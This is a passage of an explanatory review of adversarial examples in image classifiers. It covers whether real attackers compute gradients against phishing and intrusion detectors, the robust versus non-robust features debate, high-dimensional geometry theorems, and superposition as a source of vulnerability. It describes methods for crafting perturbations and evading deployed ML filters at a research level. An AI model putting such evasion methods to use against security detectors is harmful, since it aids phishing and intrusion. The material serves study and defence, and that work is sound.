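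Evidence from deployed defences is similar. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that employees then reported. Most belonged to small campaigns, which give automated systems little data to learn from. The senders had usually registered their web addresses long before using them, so the addresses didn't look suspiciously new. Neither small campaigns nor early registration depends on a perturbation.

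### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The best-known sceptics are Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group that included researchers from Meta and Norton. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from an adversarial example or a gradient computation. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning phishing detector had been uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a smaller set of phishing pages more closely and found tactics that had been known for decades, such as restyling a company's name or stretching its logo.

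They explain this mainly in economic terms. An offender will choose the cheapest method that works, and computation is often not the main cost. One practitioner they quote considers it far more expensive to build a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past hidden detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm. Researchers who count only queries would conclude that the winners' method took less effort, even though it may have taken much more time.

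Attackers also have to defeat a whole system, often without feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, including long series of test queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. Because the result is delayed, a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message or whether machine learning was involved. Academic work rarely reproduces these conditions. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that the group found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

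The sceptics' argument is especially strong for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in internet traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) supports it, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients in this field. Outsiders can't normally see a detector's weights or send it test queries. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one without affecting others.

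Parts of this case have good replies. Evidence of such attacks would be hard to find even if they were common, because a victim who sees a strange file or image usually can't tell how it was made. The sample of phishing pages was also unlikely to contain the strongest attacks, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector confidently wrong, and a page that succeeded would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, and they end their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

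Whether an attacker uses gradients also matters less than the title suggests. According to the Gmail study, an attacker could try random changes, keep the best ones, and otherwise follow much the same procedure. The Square Attack does something similar with images. An offender who tries thousands of variants of a file against a copy of an antivirus program might therefore exploit the same weakness in the model without computing gradients. Not every successful trick is an adversarial example, however. The fraudster in wigs used forged documents, and a detector that takes its screenshot before a logo has loaded fails because of bad timing.

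Computed attacks may also become more common if simpler tricks stop working. A detector that waits for pages to load and recognises restyled logos would block some of those tricks. Meanwhile, public models have made the computation easier, and in a test, researchers used them to alter banned pictures that then got past commercial image models. Someone whose uploads a filter keeps blocking would have a reason to try the same method.

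The newest results, especially the false traffic signs and the bypass of Gmail's scanner in 2025, have strengthened the case that deployed products are vulnerable, but they haven't identified a confirmed offender. For most organisations, protection against restyled logos, forged documents and stolen passwords is therefore the more urgent expense. The lack of a confirmed offender is a weaker reason to ignore computed attacks on a product if anyone can download its model or a single error could cause a crash. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves call for forensic methods for determining whether someone computed a malicious input, which would help settle the dispute with evidence from real attacks.

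## Are the exploited patterns errors or real regularities in the data?

An attack succeeds only if the network responds strongly to patterns that people don't notice. Earlier researchers mostly treated this response as a defect, caused for example by too little training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. If they were right, better training methods might gradually remove it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that many of these patterns are real regularities that occur in ordinary photographs and help predict the correct label of new ones. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but training for accuracy alone gives ears no priority over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

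### Robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

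Here E is the average over images and their labels. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

E[ inf_{δ∈Δ} y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, and inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. For a useful but non-robust feature, the average of these lowest values is negative, so under attack the feature tends to indicate the wrong class.

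Two made-up features of a 32 × 32 colour image show the difference. Both have a usefulness of 0.6, and the attacker may change each value in the image by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. A brightness feature adds up 20 neighbouring values, each with a weight of 0.2. The attacker can lower it by at most 20 × 0.2 × 0.031, or about 0.13, which leaves a usefulness of 0.47. A texture feature adds up all 3,072 values, with weights of +0.07 or −0.07 arranged like noise. The attacker can lower it by 3,072 × 0.07 × 0.031, or about 6.7, which reduces its usefulness to −6.1. On unaltered images, the two features are equally good evidence of the class, and ordinary training does not distinguish between them.

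### Training on robust features alone

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them. They worked with CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained a network on images that they attacked afresh at each step, a method called adversarial training. Such a network relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer.
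3. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. Because they had picked the starting image at random, whatever remained of it said nothing about the label.
4. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the results for ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

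| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered with the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

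Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network fairly robust, so the weakness depends partly on the data. But filtering the images is not enough to defend a network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network trained on filtered images classified only 2.0% of the test images correctly under attack, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They found that the new network had learned brittle features again, so the filtered images still contained some.

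### Training on images that look mislabeled

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether brittle features are enough to classify normal images:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class t and used 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to t. The perturbation had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, less than a third of the length of a full 8/255 change to every value.
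3. They relabeled the perturbed image as t.
4. They trained a new network on the relabeled images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

They chose the target class t at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in another, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Random guessing would give 10%. On photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

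The result with the fixed rule is especially surprising because every label in that training set looks wrong to a person. Someone who learned from it would call every cat a deer and fail on the whole test set, yet the network correctly classified many real photographs.

The images labeled "cat" were pictures of birds with a faint pattern that the original network associated with cats. The new network's success on the test set means that real cat photographs also contain this pattern. If the pattern were only a quirk of the original network, learning it wouldn't have helped the new network classify real photographs.

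A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the resulting images gave only 5.8% of the test images their true label. It gave 65.5% of them the label assigned by the fixed rule, as a person would have done.

The higher accuracy with random targets is weaker evidence, because PGD can also add faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that these could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They don't explain the accuracy with the fixed rule, where the robust features of the original picture consistently point to the wrong answer.

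Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this restated their own explanation. A network can learn to classify real images by copying another network's features only if those features work on real images.

Later experiments have reproduced the finding. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of medical images, and the new networks scored well above chance on all five. On tissue images, for example, accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. The experiment doesn't show how a network stores such patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025),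 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the same result to overlap between useful features inside the network.

### Why perturbations transfer

If brittle features are real regularities in the data, two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those features will often affect both. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool one network with perturbations computed on another, even though the two shared no training images.

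Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had computed on a ResNet-50. The better a design then did on normal test images, the more often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design. Five designs are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the designs differ in how readily they learn the ResNet-50's brittle features.

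### Some adversarial examples are just errors

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. He trained ten extra networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same task as the target network f, and looked for a perturbation that minimises

J(f, x + δ, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ J(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where J is the loss, t is the wrong class and y is the true one. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten correct. With ε = 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). But it made a newly trained network choose the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

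Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The network trained on PGD images classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, compared with only 2.5% for the network trained on his images. The second network had therefore learned nothing useful about real photographs from his perturbations.

He also built a task with no brittle features at all. Every image was almost uniformly black or white, with slight noise, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. After a deep network had trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 reversed almost all of its answers. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so in this case the weakness was a defect of training.

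Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that fixing a network's errors won't make it robust while it still relies on useful but brittle features. They also pointed out that a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer, which supports their explanation of transfer. Both points seem right, although the original paper's title suggests the stronger claim that Nakkiran disputed.

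The formal definition has held up less well. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data, for instance by adding a term that is zero for every real photograph but that an attacker can make large. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a similar construction, and Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their formulas allow it. But a feature of this kind couldn't have produced the fixed-rule result, because its useful part is robust and would have pointed to the wrong class. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the formulas alone would suggest.

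Whether attacks exploit errors or real regularities depends partly on the size of the input change allowed (ε). Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and measured how much each successful PGD attack on the original changed the copies' outputs. They compared this change with the typical difference in outputs between images of the two classes. At ε = 3/255, 39.6% of the attacks changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of that difference, which suggests that they exploited errors specific to one network. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The method assumes that whatever affects all the copies is a feature of the data, but the copies could also share a defect from their common design or training.

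The errors were also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the network correctly classified about 86% of the images designed not to transfer again, while about 95% of ordinary PGD images kept their wrong class. An attacker who can't control exactly how an image reaches the model would therefore prefer to exploit shared features.

### How useful are the brittle patterns?

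Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a feature can help with labeled classification without being useful more broadly. They extracted robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from supervised networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then trained networks on these images by three methods that use no labels: matching different views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained a simple linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. In the worst case, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

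Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it, because Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features predict labels. The poor transfer also limits their explanation of why attacks transfer, since transfer seems to require similar training methods as well as similar data.

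Brittle features can mislead a network even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.00% of the photographs, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.28%. When the researchers removed fine detail from the photographs that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. Some of this recovery may be due to chance, because the ordinary network had got all of those photographs wrong and could only improve. Overall, the ordinary network still gained more from relying on brittle features than it lost.

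### An unexpected benefit for privacy

Someone with the weights of a face-recognition network can use gradients to generate pictures that resemble the people in its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that this is harder when the network relies on non-robust features, which are patterns meaningless to people. Such a network encodes less of what a face looks like.

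To test the effect, researchers combined ordinary training with a step much like the mislabeled-image experiment. They perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and trained the network to give that class as its answer. A separate network recognised the right person in 84% of the pictures reconstructed from ordinary networks, but in only 6.5% of those from networks trained this way.

Protecting the privacy of training data can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Torp and colleagues found this trade-off in three existing privacy defences. One of these, which trains only part of the network on the private photographs, cut the reconstruction rate from 88.2% to 19.0%. But the network's robust accuracy (its accuracy under adversarial attack) fell from 89.9% to zero at ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Four defences that disrupt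 the attacker's gradient steps didn't show this trade-off. The study covers only image classifiers, so it is unclear whether a similar trade-off exists in language models.

### Why ordinary tests miss the weakness

Relying on a useful but brittle feature lowers the training loss, so ordinary training strengthens the network's reliance on it. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same brittle features intact, so relying on these features also raises the test score.

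Mouton and colleagues' results on tissue images show how accuracy on a normal test set can mislead a developer. An ordinary network reached 88.55% accuracy on the normal test set and an adversarially trained one reached 76.08%, so a developer comparing only these scores would choose the ordinary network. With blur, noise and similar distortions, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 45.78%. Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, the ordinary network classified almost no images correctly. A larger test set of normal tissue images would have given a more precise estimate of the ordinary network's accuracy on such images, but it would not have revealed either failure.

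## What in the network's internal representation makes small changes so powerful?

Photographs contain brittle patterns that predict the label, but this alone doesn't explain why a faint trace of one can outweigh everything else in a picture. Researchers have looked for the reason in the shape of the regions a network assigns to each class, and in how a layer packs many features into a limited number of units.

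### Boundaries close to the data

Photographs take up very little of the space of possible images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, while almost every random combination of pixel values looks like static. Ordinary training determines how a network classifies photographs, but leaves its answers largely unconstrained in most directions that lead away from them.

Tanay and Griffin showed how this freedom can bring a class boundary very close to the data. Suppose every image has two values, with all dogs at (1, 0) and all cats at (−1, 0). A classifier with the score x₁ gets every image right, and an attacker has to move a dog by 1 to reach the boundary, where the score is zero. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ also gets every image right, because x₂ is always 0, but lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.1 makes it classify a dog as a cat. Measuring accuracy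 on unmodified images can't distinguish the two classifiers. Tanay and Griffin found that the boundaries of linear classifiers tilt this way when the classifiers overfit, and that a stronger penalty on large weights reduces the tilt.

### How large is a class region?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far the class regions of deep networks extend beyond photographs. They defined a class region as the set of images for which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To sample a region, they started with images of random pixel values and used a procedure similar to PGD to raise the log-probability of the class until the image entered the region. The only constraint was that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

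They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure was the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio of a class region | Participation ratio of photographs of one class |
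|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

A different estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network's regions and about 20 for photographs. Samples from the network's regions looked like static. With CLIP, the region for a string of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

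A simple model shows why the dimension of a region matters. Suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, centred at a random point. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the region has no width. Each of them adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image and a region of 20 dimensions, this term is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. For a region of 3,060 dimensions, it is only 2. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image.

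In Salvatore and colleagues' calculation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those that extend in every direction. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times that produced by changing every value by 8/255. The model explains why the distance shrinks as the dimension grows, but not why invisible changes are enough.

They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70%. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from them. The average squared distance was close to zero for the largest regions and about 600 for the smallest. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, however, the regions for horses, dogs and deer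 had ratios of only 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them were recognisable as those animals.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust unless their class regions shrink to roughly the dimension of human concepts, but their comparison doesn't establish which property causes the other. Every sample starts as random noise, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies about equally in all directions and so has a participation ratio near the maximum. A fragile network would therefore show a high dimension under this procedure whatever made it fragile. A stronger test would be to train networks to have smaller regions and check whether their robust accuracy improves.

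### When must small perturbations exist?

For some kinds of data, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved this using a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Take a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and a class region that covers at most half of it. The other classes cover the remaining half or more. The points within a distance ε of those classes then make up at least this share of the sphere:

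1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Extending one hemisphere of a globe by 0.1 adds only about 5% of the surface. With n = 3,072 dimensions, the extended hemisphere covers all but about one point in 7 million. So hardly any point in the class region is more than 0.1 from a different class, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the corresponding result with a misprint corrected. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to a class, a random image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

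1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class's images, relative to an even spread over the cube. If the images are evenly spread, U is 1, and a budget of ε = 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%. If U is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number for the same budget, so it guarantees nothing.

Real photographs are far more tightly clustered than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of a box that just contained the images of one class and was aligned with the directions in which those images vary. For 32 × 32 pixel pictures of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.8n), so U is above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The estimate is rough because they had to add many altered copies of each picture, but the guarantee would fail even if the density were a tiny fraction of this estimate.

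Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes and trained a separate network for each size. For one adversarially trained network design, the root-mean-square change needed to fool the network on 90% of the seed pictures fell from about 6.6 steps (out of 255) at 64 × 64 pixels to about 1.2 at 400 × 400. Concentration of measure can't explain this result if the theorem's assumption fails. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the images, the network design or both.

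Higher resolution alone doesn't make a task fragile. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the smallest ℓ2 change that can defeat every classifier grows in proportion to the image's width, so the task is as hard to attack as before. Ordinary networks still became more fragile on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in training. The content of the images matters too. CIFAR-10 photographs have almost as many values as 56 × 56 digits, but networks trained on them were much easier to attack, even after adversarial training.

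Some theorems start from a classifier's existing errors. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proved that an attacker can use small changes to raise a small error rate, such as 1%, to almost 100% if the data are spread out enough, a condition known as concentration of measure. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how far real datasets meet this condition and concluded that it isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

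### The theorem for convolutional networks

Another group of theorems concerns the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the distances in the proof were larger than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced them to essentially the smallest possible. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

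- The weights are random draws from a normal distribution, as at the start of training.
- The network chooses between two classes according to the sign of a single output.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the number of channels (values per image position) in each layer is at most a fixed multiple of the number in the layer before.
- There are enough image positions, and the number of channels lies between a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions and the number of positions itself.
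- The activation function is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, and meets a few further requirements. This excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.
- No input value is larger than 1 in size.

For any such input, one gradient step changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of weights. The limit on the step's ℓ2 length doesn't grow with the size of the image. A larger image spreads the same length over more values, so the typical change to each of n values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

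The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability: the output is no larger than some number a, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Along a path of that length, the gradient stays at least 2C/3 long. Following it changes the output by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a and so enough to reverse the sign. The argument resembles the linear explanation of attacks, but Daniely and Mehalel prove that the gradient stays nearly constant instead of assuming it.

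"Most" in their title refers to networks with random weights, so the theorem shows that a common design is fragile before training begins, but it doesn't cover trained networks. Training could in principle remove that fragility, and adversarial training does remove some of it.

### Does human vision refute inevitability?

People still recognise a cat after a perturbation that makes a network misclassify it, which suggests that robust classification of photographs is possible. This is compatible with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues because photographs seem to break its assumption. The theorem applies to any way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it, so if photographs were evenly spread over the cube, almost every photograph of a cat would be a small change away from an image that people wouldn't call a cat. That doesn't seem to be true, and the measured volumes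 also suggest that photographs break the assumption.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a more general version of this argument. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its images packed into a very small volume. The classes must also lie far enough apart, so packing alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Nobody has a practical way to check whether classes of real photographs are far enough apart.

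Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier of photographs need not be fragile, but the comparison with networks somewhat favours people. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have faced perturbations designed for networks, not white-box attacks on themselves. Human judgement also defines the correct label for an adversarial example, so a person with enough time to look can hardly be wrong.

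The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions for human concepts has a related problem, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only collections of photographs. People would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint static added in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images that people call a cat therefore extends in more directions than the set of cat photographs, though it is probably still much smaller than a network's class region.

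Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the size of the allowed change and the norm used to measure it. For photographs, the theorems don't rule out networks that are much more robust than today's. The way networks store features may help explain why ordinary training doesn't produce them.

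### Superposition and interference

A layer with 20 units can store 20 features without overlap if each one has a direction at right angles to all the others. A network can often use many more features than that. Spaces with many dimensions have room for a great number of directions that are *almost* at right angles, so a layer can store the extra features with slight overlaps. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

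Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the necessary conditions are common. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

Suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ, a list of numbers with length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. To read the strength of a target feature t, the next layer projects h onto the target's direction:

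vₜ·h = aₜ + Σ aᵢ(vₜ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ t.

The first term is the target feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps the target's.

Suppose 100 features each overlap the target's direction by 0.1. On an ordinary picture, perhaps three of them are fully active, with a strength of 1, and together add 0.3 to the target's reading. The network can learn to remove this interference by subtracting 0.3 and treating any negative result as zero. An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.05 each, which adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, more than the 0.3 that the network subtracts. As in the linear model with thousands of pixels, many small changes add up because the attacker coordinates them.

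How much the attacker gains depends on how size is measured in the attacker's budget. Raising the target itself by 0.5 would take a change ten times as large as any of the 100 small ones. But the small changes together have an ℓ2 length of √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, so by that measure they are just as large as the direct change. With 400 such features, changes with the same combined ℓ2 length would add 1.0 to the reading. Gorton and Lewis add that the effect can build up through a network, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

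### Controlled tests of superposition

Nobody knows the complete list of features in an ordinary network, so Gorton and Lewis used a small one in which they knew every feature. It compressed 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 versions on data with different degrees of sparsity. Sparser data led the network to pack more features into each unit. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step 10% as long as an average input, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

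Vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per unit. It dropped temporarily where the network arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the number. Because this experiment changed the data along with the superposition, a test in the reverse direction is a useful check. Gorton and Lewis ran one by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features, and in the pair of networks they examined closely, the one trained on the mix had about half the average interference of the ordinary one.

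Stevinson and colleagues studied a classification task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. Each input contained several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. The network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes.

A made-up example with four classes and a layer of two units shows how an attack works. The layer gives classes 1 and 3 opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 opposite directions along the other. The score for class 1 is therefore the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4.

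| | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Attacked input | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The attack changes each total by only 0.1. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so it is still the correct answer, but the network now outputs class 2. Half of the attack's effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. With four units, the network could have kept the classes separate, and the same attack would have failed, with class 1 scoring 0.9 and class 2 scoring 0.8.

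In general, suppose W is the matrix that turns the input into the layer's activations, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network uses to score classes j and k. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation for turning j into k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, versus about zero for random directions. The close match is less surprising given that their main network is linear, which makes the formula the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

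Their other experiments provide better evidence that superposition causes the weakness. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned separate directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. Adding classes without adding units steadily lowered robust accuracy. When they forced one class to keep a direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

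### Why shared geometry lets attacks transfer

The four-class example also shows when an attack will work on another network. Suppose a second network rotates all four directions by the same angle. The overlaps stay the same, so the second network makes the same error on the attacked input. Suppose a third network instead pairs class 1 with class 4 and class 2 with class 3. On the attacked input, its score is 0.9 − 0.0 = 0.9 for class 1 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for class 2. Class 1 leads by 0.3, as it did before the attack.

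Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and varied how often features occurred together in the data. Features that often occur together interfere more, so training pushes them into arrangements that reduce the interference. With independent features, the networks learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

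The explanation that networks share attacks because they learn the same brittle features must also account for how they arrange those features. Two networks may detect the same features yet respond differently to an attack if they arrange them differently. Networks trained on similar data are more likely to arrange features similarly. Nobody has measured how much shared arrangements contribute to the transfer of attacks between commercial models.

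### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When an attack makes the network classify a truck as a car, it also changes the scores for horses, ships and other classes. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict these other changes. They left out the original and target classes because the attack's goal determines how their scores change.

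On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-unit network was much less accurate on unaltered images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had a similar effect. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

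Overlap between class directions clearly shapes attacks on heavily compressed networks. But in a network with enough units for all ten classes, overlaps in the last layer predict very little about the attack, with a correlation of 0.16 among successful attacks. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but these experiments didn't measure them.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study the inner layers of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, which superposition should make harder. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. Attacked images also activated more of the directions. In the last stage of the network, the PGD attack raised the average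 number of active directions from 126 to 351.

This support is indirect, because adversarial training might simplify activations in other ways that make them easier to reconstruct, for example by making them vary along fewer directions. The researchers had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on robustness, so they couldn't repeat the most informative part of their small experiment.

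### A conflicting result

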